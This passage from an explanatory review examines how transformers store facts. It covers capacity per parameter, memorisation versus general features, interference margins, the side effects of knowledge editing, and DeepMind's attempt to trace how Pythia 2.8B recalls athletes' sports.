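How close these models come to the counting bound depends on the precision of their weights. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded trained weights to 8 bits, the models lost almost no capacity, so they were using at least a quarter of the available bits. At 4 bits, capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter. Low-precision models store more if they train at that precision from the start. With a suitable schedule for the learning rate (the size of each training step), Paudel and Sheshappanavar's models stored 1.68 bits per parameter with 8-bit weights, 1.23 with 4-bit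 weights and 0.41 with weights that could only be −1, 0 or 1. Each figure is between a fifth and a third of what the weights could hold.

With the usual schedule, the three-valued models first gained capacity and then seemed to lose most of it, ending at 0.155 bits per parameter. Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced the drop to the birth month, which the models never learned to predict. The models became extremely confident in their wrong guesses about it, which cancelled out much of the capacity measured from other facts. Their other predictions hardly changed, so it is unclear how much knowledge they actually lost.

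### From stored examples to general features

A model has to store random facts one by one, but most text has structure it can learn instead. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) studied how a small network moves from storing examples to learning general features. They used the toy model that compresses and reconstructs feature values, with 10,000 features and two hidden dimensions. Each feature was zero 99.9% of the time, so a typical example had about ten active features. They trained the model on a fixed set of examples, whereas earlier experiments had used an endless supply of new ones.

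When the training set was small, the feature directions looked random, but the compressed vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network was storing whole examples in superposition. This works because two examples with ten active features out of 10,000 rarely share any, so they are nearly orthogonal before compression. When the training set was large, five of the features formed a pentagon, and the network ignored nearly all the others.

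Between the two, the error on new examples rose before it fell again, a pattern researchers call double descent. It is surprising because more training data normally reduces this error. The network's weights also peaked in size before the switch and then shrank.

Adam Jermyn repeated the experiment and found the same switch, although general features appeared at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. He found that the switching point depended on how often the features were active, but not on the weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. General features appeared once the training set contained each feature about ten times, which takes about 10,000 examples if each feature is active in 0.1% of them. This rule held less well in networks with more hidden dimensions.

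Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) later reported that the original networks' messy, unexplained behaviour between the two regimes was a failure of training. With better learning rates, storing examples gave the lowest training error up to about 500,000 examples, though above about 1,000 the network stored clusters of similar examples instead of single ones. Networks that switched away from storing examples at around 10,000 had therefore not found the solution with the lowest training error.

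Morris and colleagues saw double descent in language models trained on web text too. It began when the information in the dataset exceeded the model's capacity, and they suggest that a full model has to share information between examples to save space. Song and Ye's results show that learning speed matters as well as capacity. They trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number, a task with a general rule. Some models had more than enough capacity to memorise the training set but learned the rule without memorising the examples first. Only larger models memorised first, because they could memorise faster than they could learn the rule.

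A general rule can't replace storing arbitrary facts. A model can learn that athletes play sports, but it still has to store which sport each athlete plays. Jermyn also tried a set of 30,000 examples in which one example appeared five times. The network represented this example with its own direction alongside four general features, in place of the fifth. A language model may likewise have to store common facts alongside general features, although a network with two hidden dimensions is weak evidence for that.

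### Relations first, subjects later

Networks may learn what kind of answer a question needs before they learn the answer. Nichani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with simplified attention on 16 subjects and 4 relations, with 8 possible answers for each relation. At first the model spread its guesses over all 32 answers (5 bits of uncertainty). The uncertainty then fell to 3 bits and stayed there for a while before dropping to zero. During this plateau, the model chose among the 8 answers that fit the relation but did not yet use the subject. A model at this stage would answer a question about the capital of France with the capital of a random country.

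The model learns relations first because each one appears in more facts. In this experiment, every relation occurred in 16 facts and every subject in only 4, so the weights for relations received larger updates at each step. Nichani and colleagues prove that the plateau occurs if there are enough subjects. For 4 relations with 8 answers each, the theorem requires 128 subjects, and this experiment had 16, so the plateau evidently also occurs well outside the conditions of the proof. They also observed it with ordinary attention and overlapping random embeddings.

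The length of this stage depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. In *Muon Learns Facts Better*, Li, Di and colleagues (2026) analysed a similar model with S subjects and R relations, where every fact has its own answer. With plain gradient descent, the subject part takes about √(S/R) times as long to learn as the relation part, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 64 subjects and 16 relations, the ratio is 2, which matched their simulation.

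Muon, an optimiser that developers now use for some large language models, nearly removes the gap. It rescales each update so that all its independent directions have equal strength, which stops the relations from dominating. With Adam, another common optimiser, the gap can vanish or become long depending on the embeddings, and for some embeddings the model learns subjects first.

Li and colleagues studied idealised versions of these optimisers that take infinitely small steps, and used orthogonal embeddings, which kept stored facts from interfering with one another. Their results concern the speed and order of learning, not how much a model can eventually store. In Paudel and Sheshappanavar's three-valued models, Muon gave no advantage in capacity once the learning-rate schedule was right.

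### Overlapping embeddings are harder to train

Overlapping embeddings let a layer store more but make learning harder. Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) examined this trade-off in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, using a one-layer transformer with random embeddings. Each of V possible tokens is assigned a partner. The model receives a sequence of L tokens, one of which is marked, and has to output the marked token's partner.

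Their theorem describes when three steps of gradient descent are enough to learn all the pairs from N examples. For a model with width d and m neurons, one of the conditions is

N·d·√m ≥ V·L²,

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Under this condition, sequences twice as long call for four times as many examples if the model stays the same size. A wider model can make do with fewer.

Training also requires about V ln V examples for every token to appear at least once, or about 92,000 for a vocabulary of 10,000. For short sequences, that many examples are enough even if the model has close to the minimum number of parameters. For long sequences, the model needs more data or more parameters than storage alone would require. A lower bound shows that part of this extra requirement applies to any method that uses only gradients from the untrained model. Vural and colleagues observed a similar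 pattern in models they trained for much longer than three steps.

### Rare facts and nearly full models

Capacity also depends on how often each fact appears in training. When Allen-Zhu and Li showed each fact 100 times instead of 1,000, capacity fell from 2 bits per parameter to about 1. When seven eighths of the training text described other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn, capacity for the useful facts fell by a further factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but only by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000. Starting each useful biography with a special token reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a website's name, which could signal to a model that the text after it is worth learning.

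In Song and Ye's experiments, the time a model needed to memorise a dataset grew exponentially with the share of the model's capacity that the dataset took up. Their formula gives about 37 passes through the data for a dataset that fills a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 for one that fills half.

### The same density from different mechanisms

A model that stores 2 bits per parameter cannot have a separate neuron for each fact, nor can it use only layers like the hand-built one, which store far less. But we can't tell from this figure which denser method the model uses, or even which part of the model holds the facts.

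Allen-Zhu and Li removed all the feed-forward layers from some of their models and still measured about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. These models had to store their facts in attention and the embeddings. But at 100 exposures, removing the feed-forward layers reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5.

Allen-Zhu and Li also removed the last layer from models that were storing nearly as much knowledge as they could. This often destroyed much more than that layer's share of the knowledge, and they concluded that the facts were spread across layers in a complex way. The evidence for this is weak, because the last layer may also help to read out facts stored in earlier layers. They left the details of the experiment out of the paper.

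Models that store facts at the same density can also differ in what they can do. In one version of the experiment, each person had a single fixed biography, and the models still stored nearly 2 bits per parameter. But Allen-Zhu and Li had found earlier that models trained this way can recite a biography yet answer almost no questions about it.

A lookup can be dense and still readable, as the encoder for two-hot keys shows. Nichani and colleagues leave open whether large models use associative memories like theirs, and whether researchers can find a specific fact in the attention or feed-forward weights.

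## When does interference produce wrong answers?

The capacity estimates for hand-built layers assume that the layer receives exact keys. In a transformer, attention produces the key by averaging over several tokens, so part of the key comes from tokens unrelated to the fact. A margin barely above zero may therefore not be enough to prevent a wrong answer.

### Noisy keys

The hand-built layer with 20,000 facts, 4,000 neurons and 1,000 dimensions had a worst margin of about 0.28. If attention puts 70% of its weight on the name and 30% on an unrelated token, and the transformer rescales the result to length 1, the resulting vector has an overlap of 0.92 with the true key. The layer's kernel squares the overlap, so the signal falls from 1 to 0.84, while the cross-talk from other facts stays about the same. By the bell-curve estimate, the layer still recalls every fact. If attention splits its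 weight equally between the two tokens, the signal falls to 0.5, and the layer gets roughly 3% of the facts wrong.

Garcia and colleagues tested the effect of noise with a task called synthetic sequential factual recall. Each input has junk tokens, one key token, more junk tokens and a fixed query token. The transformer has to output the value that belongs to the key, so attention must find the key among the junk. The researchers trained the attention layer on its own, froze it, and then inserted feed-forward layers of 16 to 256 neurons that had learned 2,048 random facts.

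The complete transformer became reliable only once the worst margin was clearly positive. Its accuracy closely followed the share of facts with large enough margins, so the model gets facts wrong one at a time as noise increases. Attention also delivered keys that were further from the true keys when the input contained more junk.

How much noise a layer tolerates depends on its Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which it can magnify a small change in its input. If noise moves the key by a distance ε, the output moves by at most Lε. Two random value vectors of length 1 are about √2 apart, so the margin between them shrinks by at most √2Lε. The right answer is safe as long as

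ε < margin/(√2L).

Garcia and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a whole transformer block. The number of parameters still needs to grow only like N log N, provided the noise from attention stays below a limit that shrinks as L grows.

How a layer is trained also affects the transformer's accuracy. In a separate experiment with books and their authors, Garcia and colleagues trained one layer just to rank the right author first. The layer was 100% accurate on exact keys, but the transformer around it was about 90% accurate. With a layer trained to reproduce the whole value vector, the transformer reached 99.8%.

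### Crowded values

Some sets of values are harder to tell apart than others. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* measures this with a quantity called decodability, ρ. For each value uᵢ, we look for the output y of length 1 that gives uᵢ the largest possible lead over its closest rival, where the lead over uⱼ is

(uᵢ − uⱼ)·y / |uᵢ − uⱼ|.

The decodability of the set is the lead of whichever value does worst.

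Suppose two values lie at 1 and 2 on the same axis, and the first is the correct answer. If the layer outputs 1, the first value scores 1 and the second scores 2, so the model picks the wrong answer. If the layer outputs −1, the scores are −1 and −2, and the model picks the right one. Each value scores highest for some output, so ρ is 1, the highest possible. If we add a value at 1.5, no output can make it score higher than both of the others, and ρ drops to 0. Three values at the corners of an equilateral triangle have a ρ of 0.87, and twelve values spaced evenly around a circle have a ρ of 0.26. For nearly orthogonal vectors of equal length, ρ is about 0.71.

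For a fixed number of facts, ρ predicted how large a layer had to be, with an R² above 0.97 (1 is perfect prediction) for both trained layers and the encoder–decoder design. Coherence, the largest overlap between any two values, had an R² of only 0.10 for trained layers and 0.44 for the design. One weakness of coherence is that it ignores signs, so a vector and its exact opposite have the highest possible coherence even though no pair is easier to tell apart.

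The R² comes only from value sets made with one method, which spreads points evenly over a sphere and then stretches the space by different amounts in different directions. The experiment doesn't show that ρ would predict layer size equally well for the more irregular values in a language model.

### Crowded keys, and errors that line up

Garcia and colleagues extend their margin formula to uneven embeddings by multiplying the cross-talk by three penalties. For random embeddings, each penalty is around 1.

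- The key penalty grows when a query strongly activates other stored facts.
- The value penalty grows when many stored values overlap with the difference between the right value and a rival.
- The alignment penalty grows when the facts that a query activates are the same ones whose values favour that rival.

The number of parameters the layer needs grows with the square of the product of these penalties, so doubling one penalty quadruples that number. A weaker signal increases it in the same way.

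The 100 other people named Michael show why alignment matters. Each has a kernel value of 0.25 with Michael Jordan. If their values are random, together they add noise of only about 0.11 to his margin. If they all play baseball, each takes about 0.25 from basketball's lead over baseball, for a total of 25 against a signal of 1. But if they all play basketball, they add 25 to the lead. The alignment penalty ignores the sign of the interference, so it treats helpful overlap as harmful. It gives a safe bound, but it can make a set of facts look harder to store than it is.

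Garcia and colleagues made the keys, the values or both more crowded in small layers with 128 facts, and this bound accounted for at least 95% of the resulting variation in the worst margin. To test vectors from a real model, they ran Wikipedia text through Qwen3-0.6B and used the inputs and outputs of the feed-forward layer halfway through the model as keys and values. The bound worked about as well for up to 128 pairs, and the layer size needed to recall 98% of the pairs still grew roughly as N log N for N up to 16,384 pairs. However, the tested layers were hand-built, so these results show that the theory can apply to realistic vectors, not that Qwen's own layer works this way.

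### Whitening and its cost

Crowding is partly reversible. If the values are squeezed together in some directions, we can stretch the space until they spread evenly, build a layer for the stretched values, and then undo the stretch inside the layer. This is called embedding whitening, and it is different from the whitening discussed earlier, which corrected for correlated neurons.

The method works because the stretch does not change which value wins. If each value uⱼ becomes Muⱼ + c, its score with an output y is

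y·(Muⱼ + c) = (Mᵀy)·uⱼ + y·c.

The last term is the same for every value, so a layer that works for the stretched values also works for the original ones once we multiply its output weights by Mᵀ.

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* reports that whitening made the encoder–decoder layer up to 32 times smaller. That figure is close to a best case because the experimenters had created the crowding by stretching the space, and whitening exactly reversed the stretching.

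Whitening also makes the layer more sensitive to noise. If the keys differ mainly along a direction that is squeezed a hundredfold, stretching that direction back magnifies any noise in it by a factor of a hundred. The experimenters varied the strength of whitening from none to full and trained a transformer around each resulting layer. They defined capacity as the share of facts the layer stored, and usability as the share of those stored facts the transformer could retrieve. Stronger whitening raised capacity but lowered usability. Layers with a larger Lipschitz constant were less usable.

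The experimenters suspect that this trade-off arises because a sensitive layer makes the surrounding transformer harder to train. Alternatively, the transformer may train well enough, but small errors in its keys cause wrong answers. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations because they trained each transformer around its layer. In the experiment by Garcia and colleagues, attention was trained and frozen before the layer was added, and facts with small margins still failed. Noise alone can therefore cause failures, although that experiment varied the number of neurons and not the whitening.

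### Editing as a test of shared weights

If many facts share the same weights, changing one fact should disturb others. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the size of the disturbance for ROME, the editing method by Meng and colleagues that changes one fact at a time. Let φₑ be the pattern of neuron activations for the edited fact and φⱼ the pattern for another fact. The edit changes the layer's output for the other fact by

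p × (new value − old output), where p = φₑᵀC⁻¹φⱼ / φₑᵀC⁻¹φₑ.

The matrix C is a feature covariance, like S earlier, so p measures how similar the two patterns are after whitening. The value of p is 1 for the edited fact and 0 for a fact whose whitened pattern is orthogonal to the edited fact's.

Hu and colleagues measured p between 128 facts in every layer of 11 models with up to 13 billion parameters. The values clustered around zero, more tightly in larger models, but a few were large. They conclude that disturbances build up in proportion to the number of edits and that superposition is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails. But disturbances would grow in proportion only if they pointed the same way, and since p averages about zero, many of them should cancel. With overlaps of 0.01, a thousand edits would disturb a fact by about 0.3 times the size of one edit if the signs were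 random, and by 10 times if they were all the same.

Their most striking example is also weaker than it looks, because a shared final token could explain it. In the first layer of GPT-J, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky have an overlap of 1.00, so an edit there that makes French the native language of one does the same to the other. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the two men being related in meaning. But GPT-J runs its first feed-forward layer alongside attention, so that layer receives only the embedding of the current token, and any two names that end in the same token produce identical patterns there. This would also explain why "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" overlap completely in that layer.

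### Replacing the whole layer

Garcia and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the entire feed-forward layer. Their one-layer transformer answered questions about who wrote each of 16,384 books, using a fact layer with 512 neurons, or 32 facts per neuron. To change the recorded author for 10% of the books, they trained a new layer on the full corrected list and swapped it in without adjusting the rest of the transformer. They compared this with ROME and with two methods that edit many facts at once, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. MEMIT, also by Meng and colleagues, fits all the edits together. AlphaEdit restricts its changes to directions that the preserved facts do not use.

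| Method | Edited facts correct | Edited facts correct when reworded | Other facts still correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer replacement | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.482 | 0.482 | 0.766 | 0.550 |
| MEMIT | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| ROME | 0.834 | 0.832 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

The score is the harmonic mean of the other three columns, so it is low if any one of them is low. ROME wrote most of the new facts but destroyed nearly all the old ones, while MEMIT kept the old facts but wrote almost none of the new ones. With only 2% of the facts edited, AlphaEdit scored 0.924.

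AlphaEdit's difficulty may be partly due to the number of facts it has to preserve, which is about 14,700, while the activation patterns have only 512 dimensions. That many patterns will normally use every direction in the space, so AlphaEdit has to use directions that the preserved facts use only a little. Its guarantee is therefore hardest to meet in layers that hold more facts than neurons. In a second version of the experiment, with 1,024 neurons, the best rival scored 0.847 at 10%. This fits the explanation, but that layer was also built by a different method.

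The transformer in the experiment was much simpler than a pretrained model. It had one layer and no residual connections, and it stored one relation, with a single token for each book and author. A separate small component handled ordinary language. Most importantly, the experimenters had a complete list of what the layer was supposed to store. Nobody has such a list for a layer of a large language model, and such a layer also does much besides recalling facts. The comparison between methods was also uneven, because replacement rewrites every fact while the other methods try to change only a few.

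### Side effects in pretrained models

Editing many facts damages pretrained models, though how soon depends heavily on the method and the model. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) applied up to 10,000 edits to four models. After 2,000 edits, Llama3-8B ranked the new answer above the old one 99% of the time, but its accuracy on closely related facts that should not have changed had fallen from 89% to 69%. After 5,000 edits, all four models ranked the new answer higher only about half the time. After 10,000, Llama3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had dropped from about 0.6 to 0.1.

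GPT-J's success rate fell to 48% at 5,000 edits but was back at 98% at 10,000. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether this was a real recovery or a fault in the evaluation, so the exact number of edits at which editing fails is uncertain.

Standard editing tests can miss the damage altogether. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits with five combinations of model and method. Three of the edited models, including Qwen2.5-7B edited with AlphaEdit, then scored no better than guessing on MMLU, even though the edits still tested as 100% successful. Suresh and Hariharan had found good editing scores for a smaller Qwen model after 2,000 edits, but they did not test its general abilities.

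In a milder case, fine-tuning a small set of added weights left Qwen's MMLU score unchanged. But the model's accuracy fell from 59% to 47% when it had to choose between correct, outdated and deliberately misleading documents about unedited facts. Random weight changes of the same size barely affected a related measure of its judgement. Fine-tuning also roughly tripled the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text.

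MEMIT had changed five layers of Qwen, and Anand also tested each layer's change separately. Applying the change to only one layer had almost no effect on how the model weighed documents, and removing the change from any one layer undid only about half the harm, so checking one layer at a time would not have revealed the problem.

Papers that introduce new editing methods usually report that older ones fail, and such comparisons deserve some caution. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier methods deteriorate over 4,000 edits, while its own preserves general abilities. Eight months later, *ManiEdit* (2026) reported that this same method collapsed within 500 edits, on a different model and with free-form text instead of simple facts. *ManiEdit* reports that its own method kept the model's abilities near their original level after the same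 500 edits.

Some newer results suggest that severe damage is avoidable. With the method in *FisherEdit* (2026), perplexity rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right, and finds that edited versions stayed within 2 percentage points of the originals on six general tasks. Shared weights make side effects likely, but their size depends heavily on the editing method.

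*EngramEdit* (2026) stores its edits in a separate memory of embeddings for short token sequences, rather than in the feed-forward weights. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks. A simpler method of editing the same memory also preserved most of the model's score, so the separate storage probably accounts for much of the benefit.

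## What did researchers find when they tried to read a lookup in a real model?

Researchers can edit the facts in a layer without knowing how the layer retrieves them. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work out how one language model gets from an athlete's name to the athlete's sport. They narrowed the lookup down to five feed-forward layers and ruled out the simplest account of how those layers work, but they could not explain how the neurons produce the answers.

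### Reducing the model to five layers

The researchers used Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters and 32 layers. It was the smallest model that could answer correctly for a large number of athletes. Each prompt began with an example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Without the example, the model often predicted "his" or "her" as the next word. The team chose golf for the example to avoid favouring baseball, basketball or American football, the three sports in the test.

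The team started with several thousand athletes and kept about 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. This kind of filtering can include lucky guesses. A model guessing at random among three sports would be right for about 333 of 1,000 athletes whose sports it had not learned. The 50% threshold reduces the problem, because a model that is guessing should seldom give any sport so high a probability.

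Google DeepMind then removed as much of the model as possible without losing the answers. Near the end of the computation, a few attention heads fetch the sport, mostly from the last token of the name. The most important is head 20 in layer 16 (counting layers from 0), which applies a fixed linear map to whatever vector it reads. Combining this map with the model's output vectors for "baseball", "basketball" and "football" gives three weighted sums, one score for each sport. Replacing everything from layer 16 onwards with these sums reduced accuracy only from 100% to 98%. The weights came from the model and not from training on the athletes, so there was little risk of overfitting.

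The team then gave the model only the name and a start marker, and replaced the output of every attention layer from layer 2 onwards with its average. Finally, they did the same to feed-forward layer 1. The table shows how often the three sums still picked the right sport.

| Version of the model | Read after layer 6 | Read after layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Three weighted sums replace the later layers | about 90% | 98% |
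| Also name alone, and no attention from layer 2 | 85% | 94% |
| Also no feed-forward layer 1 | 81% | 90% |

For names of exactly two tokens, the team could also fix the attention patterns in layers 0 and 1. The input to layer 2 then becomes a vector for the first name plus a vector for the surname. The reduced model consists of this sum, feed-forward layers 2 to 6, and the three weighted sums at the end. It still gets the sport right for 86% of these athletes.

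The five layers have about 10,000 neurons each, or 50,000 in total. In the reduced model, only these neurons can combine the two halves of a name, so anyone who understood them would understand the lookup.

### Two possible mechanisms

One neuron can recognise one name by computing an AND of its two tokens. The team called their first hypothesis single-step detokenization. It lets each neuron serve several names. A neuron for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, for example, would compute

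(Michael OR Tim) AND (Jordan OR Duncan).

This neuron also fires for Tim Jordan, and it promotes facts about Tim Duncan when the input is Michael Jordan. But every name activates a different set of neurons, so the correct facts add up across the set while the wrong ones mostly don't. Each neuron reads the tokens directly and writes out all the facts the model stores about the names it fires for. A single layer could do this, so if a model spread the work over five layers, those layers would work in parallel.

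The other hypothesis, hash and lookup, has two stages. Early layers turn each pair of tokens into a vector nearly orthogonal to the vector for every other pair, even one that shares a token. Later layers then add the athlete's sport. After hashing, a single neuron can detect baseball players in general, which the four-name constraint makes impossible when the input is a plain sum of tokens. Hashing requires no knowledge of the world, so the early layers should treat real athletes and made-up names alike, and they shouldn't make the sport any easier to read.

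The team deliberately stated both hypotheses in a strong form to get clear predictions. They did not expect either to be exactly true.

### Tests of single-step detokenization

Cutting the connections between the five layers significantly reduced performance, which suggests that the layers don't work purely in parallel. For each pair of layers, the team replaced the earlier layer's contribution to the later layer's input with its average, but left its contribution to the final readout unchanged. The drop was especially large for connections that start at layer 2. The loss and the model's probabilities changed more than its accuracy did, since one cut rarely lowers the correct sport's probability below another sport's.

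Google DeepMind concluded that later layers probably use something that layer 2 computes, but layer 2 might instead do the same thing to every name, such as doubling the surname vector, and later layers might depend on that. Cutting the connection would then cause damage even though layer 2 had not looked anything up.

A second prediction is that the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team tested this with nine facts about Michael Jordan. Google DeepMind lists these as his sport, the state where he went to college, the year the NBA drafted him, his team, his league, his shirt number, an Olympic year, the team he owned and the film he starred in. For each neuron in the five layers, the team replaced its activation at "Jordan" with its average over all the athletes and recorded how much the probability of each right answer changed.

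The effects on different facts were very weakly correlated. Of the 36 pairs of facts, only the effects on the draft year (1984) and the Olympic year (1992) were moderately correlated, perhaps because both answers are years. This is good evidence against the idea that neurons each respond to a few names and output everything about them, although it comes from only one athlete.

A low correlation is weaker evidence against a layer in which every neuron helps store thousands of facts. In the hand-built layer with 20,000 facts, each neuron's noise is about six times as large as its signal, so the neurons' effects on two facts about the same person would be only weakly correlated, even though every neuron helps store both. A low correlation can therefore mean either that different neurons store the two facts or that the same neurons store both, along with too many other facts for a strong correlation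 to appear.

The third test was designed to find which neurons compute the AND. It used the non-linear excess, which is 1 for an AND and 0 for anything linear. For Michael Jordan, the formula is

E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name + Jordan) − E(Michael + other surname) + E(neither).

Each E is the average value of some quantity, such as a neuron's activation, over names of that kind. An OR would give −1. The team computed the averages from every combination of about 100 first names and 100 surnames, about 10,000 names in all.

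Comparing the excess before and after a neuron's nonlinearity shows whether the neuron computes an AND or merely passes one on. Suppose that a neuron's input is 1 for Michael Jordan, 0 for names that match only one token, and −1 for names that match neither. The excess of the input is 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0. A ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the excess of the output is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and the neuron has computed an AND. If its input is instead 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for everyone else, the excess is already 1 before the ReLU, and earlier neurons must have done the work. (Pythia uses GELU, a smoother version of ReLU that behaves similarly here.)

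For each athlete, the team took every neuron whose excess grew across its nonlinearity, multiplied the growth by the neuron's direct effect on the readout, and added up the results. They compared the sum with the total excess that reached the readout. If detokenization happened in a single step, the two would be about equal, but the sum was a median of 23% of the total. Most of the AND signal apparently passed through at least two neurons before reaching the readout.

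The Google DeepMind team considers this strong evidence against the hypothesis, but is wary of relying on it too much. The measure takes differences of differences, and the team made many subjective choices about which neurons to count, though they report that other choices gave similar results. Neurons that only amplify an answer also lower the ratio. For example, early neurons might recognise a name and write the sport in one step, while later neurons strengthen that answer. This could be consistent with all three results. The mechanism as a whole would no longer be single-step, but its early neurons would still be readable.

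### Tests of hash and lookup

To see where the sport becomes readable, the team trained a linear probe on the residual stream after each layer. They used 80% of the names for training and the other 20% for testing, and repeated this with ten random splits. Testing on separate names is essential because the stream has 2,560 dimensions, so a linear probe trained on at most about 1,200 names can fit any labels, even random ones.

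If the early layers only hashed names, test accuracy would stay flat through those layers and then jump. On the summed tokens alone, the probe was right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing, probably because some tokens occur mainly in the names of athletes who play one sport. From there, accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, so even the early layers add information about the sport. The largest increase came between layers 4 and 5, so the later layers may still specialise somewhat in lookup.

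Pure hashing also does not explain why the model treats known names differently. The team made every combination of the single-token first names and surnames in their data and compared the names of known athletes with the rest. The feed-forward layers produced larger outputs for the known names. The difference already appeared in layer 1, which is not among the five lookup layers. Layer 1 seems to help later attention heads detect whether a name belongs to an athlete. Some of the names treated as unknown must belong to real people, but after spot checks the team did not expect this to change the result much.

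A third test favoured hashing. The team measured how far each trained layer F departs from the rule that swapping two surnames leaves the sum of a linear layer's outputs unchanged, using

|F(A) + F(B) − F(C) − F(D)| / |F(A) + F(B) − F(C′) − F(D′)|.

Here A and B are two known names, C and D are the same names with their surnames swapped, and C′ and D′ are unrelated unknown names. The ratio is 0 for a linear layer and about 1 if the swapped names have no more in common with the originals than random names do.

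For most of the five layers, the ratio was between 0.6 and 0.7. The residual stream changes more gradually because each layer only adds to it, and its ratio rose from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6. The ratios hardly changed when A and B were unknown names, as the hashing hypothesis predicts.

Any nonlinear layer departs from the rule to some degree, so the comparison with untrained layers matters most. When the team randomly shuffled the weights and biases, the ratio fell to between 0.2 and 0.4. Training therefore made these layers better at separating names that share tokens. But the result does not show that separating names is their main function, since a layer that looks up facts also has to give swapped names different outputs.

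The team settled on a partial version of the hypothesis, in which the early layers mostly hash names but also add some information about the sport, and later layers strengthen that information. They describe this version as extremely hard to falsify. Almost any gradual mixture of hashing and lookup would also fit their results, so the hypothesis is little help in working out what a given neuron does.

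### The baseball neuron

A few of the 50,000 neurons had a recognisable role. The clearest example was neuron 6045 in layer 5, which responds more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes. If we pick one baseball player and one other athlete at random, the baseball player activates the neuron more strongly about 89% of the time (an ROC AUC of 89.3%), compared with 50% by chance.

The neuron also affects the model's answers by raising the score of "baseball" and lowering the score of "football" through head 20 in layer 16. When the team fixed the neuron's activation at its average value, the model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284, which is equivalent to the typical probability of the right answer falling from about 85% to 75%. Setting the activation to zero raised the loss to 0.559, or a probability of about 57%. The model evidently relies on this neuron but can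 usually still give the right sport without it.

A neuron like this could be looking up athletes or just amplifying a baseball signal from earlier layers. Its input weights partly align with its own output weights (a cosine similarity of 0.46) and with the direction that makes the model answer "baseball" (0.22), so it amplifies the signal to some extent. But after the team removed these directions from its input, along with a third that separates baseball from the other two sports, its ROC AUC was still 83%. So the neuron must respond to something besides the baseball signal the model uses for its final answer.

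The team tried to show that this something was information about individual athletes. They kept only the part of each athlete's vector that was orthogonal to the vectors of the roughly 1,500 other athletes, which removed about 60% of the 2,560 dimensions. They reasoned that the remainder would be unique to that athlete. The neuron still had a ROC AUC of about 60% on these remainders, and the result initially excited one member of the team.

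They later realised that the result could be an illusion. Suppose that each baseball player's vector is a shared "baseball" direction plus a lot of random noise. Because of the noise, a combination of the other players' vectors can only approximate the shared direction. Removing that approximation leaves some of the shared direction behind, and the neuron could respond to what remains. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish between looking up individual athletes and detecting a signal they share.

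The label "baseball neuron" is also too narrow. In news articles, the neuron responded to baseball and sometimes to other sports such as cricket. In Wikipedia articles, it also responded to "External" in the heading "External links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A researcher who looked only at athletes would have missed these other responses.

### Multi-token embeddings

Nanda and colleagues could not explain the neurons, but they could describe what the layers produce as a whole, which they call a multi-token embedding. A model's embedding table assigns a vector to each token, and the early layers seem to do the same for names that span several tokens. The feed-forward layers turn the sum of the name's tokens into a vector that represents the person. Later layers can extract attributes such as "plays basketball" from this vector with a weighted sum.

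The best evidence for this is that the three weighted sums still usually gave the correct sport when the model saw only a name, with a small drop in accuracy. The model therefore looks up the sport whether or not the prompt asks about it. Nanda and colleagues also mention a related study in which attention heads still retrieved an athlete's sport when the prompt asked about something else.

They also tested whether early layers work mainly with nearby tokens in ordinary text. Using passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text, they compared the model's internal vectors for a token when it was given the full passage and when it was given only that token and up to nine tokens before it. The vectors were very similar in the early layers and became less so between layers 0 and 10. But even at layer 0, the cosine similarity was often below 0.95, so information from further back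 already had some effect. The differences were largest for punctuation and for common words such as "and" and "of". Looking up names may be an important function of the early layers, but they also do other things.

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they are generalising from athletes. They expect other simple facts about people and things to work the same way, but not necessarily questions that take several steps or facts with a richer structure.

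### Far fewer facts than neurons

The team chose facts about people because they expected a model to store them in superposition, but their test used only 1,500 facts. The five layers have 50,000 neurons, more than 30 for each fact. Recording which of three sports each athlete plays takes only about 2,400 bits, while the five layers have about 260 million weights. The model could have stored these particular facts without superposition.

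Nanda and colleagues recognise this weakness. They expect that Pythia 2.8B knows more than 50,000 facts, so each of these neurons would have to help store many unrelated ones. If so, most of what a neuron does has nothing to do with athletes and would look like noise in a study of athletes. Alternatively, the model may use a simpler mechanism for athletes that the team didn't think of. They describe the two hypotheses they tested as fairly specific guesses among many possible ones. The results don't settle which explanation is true.

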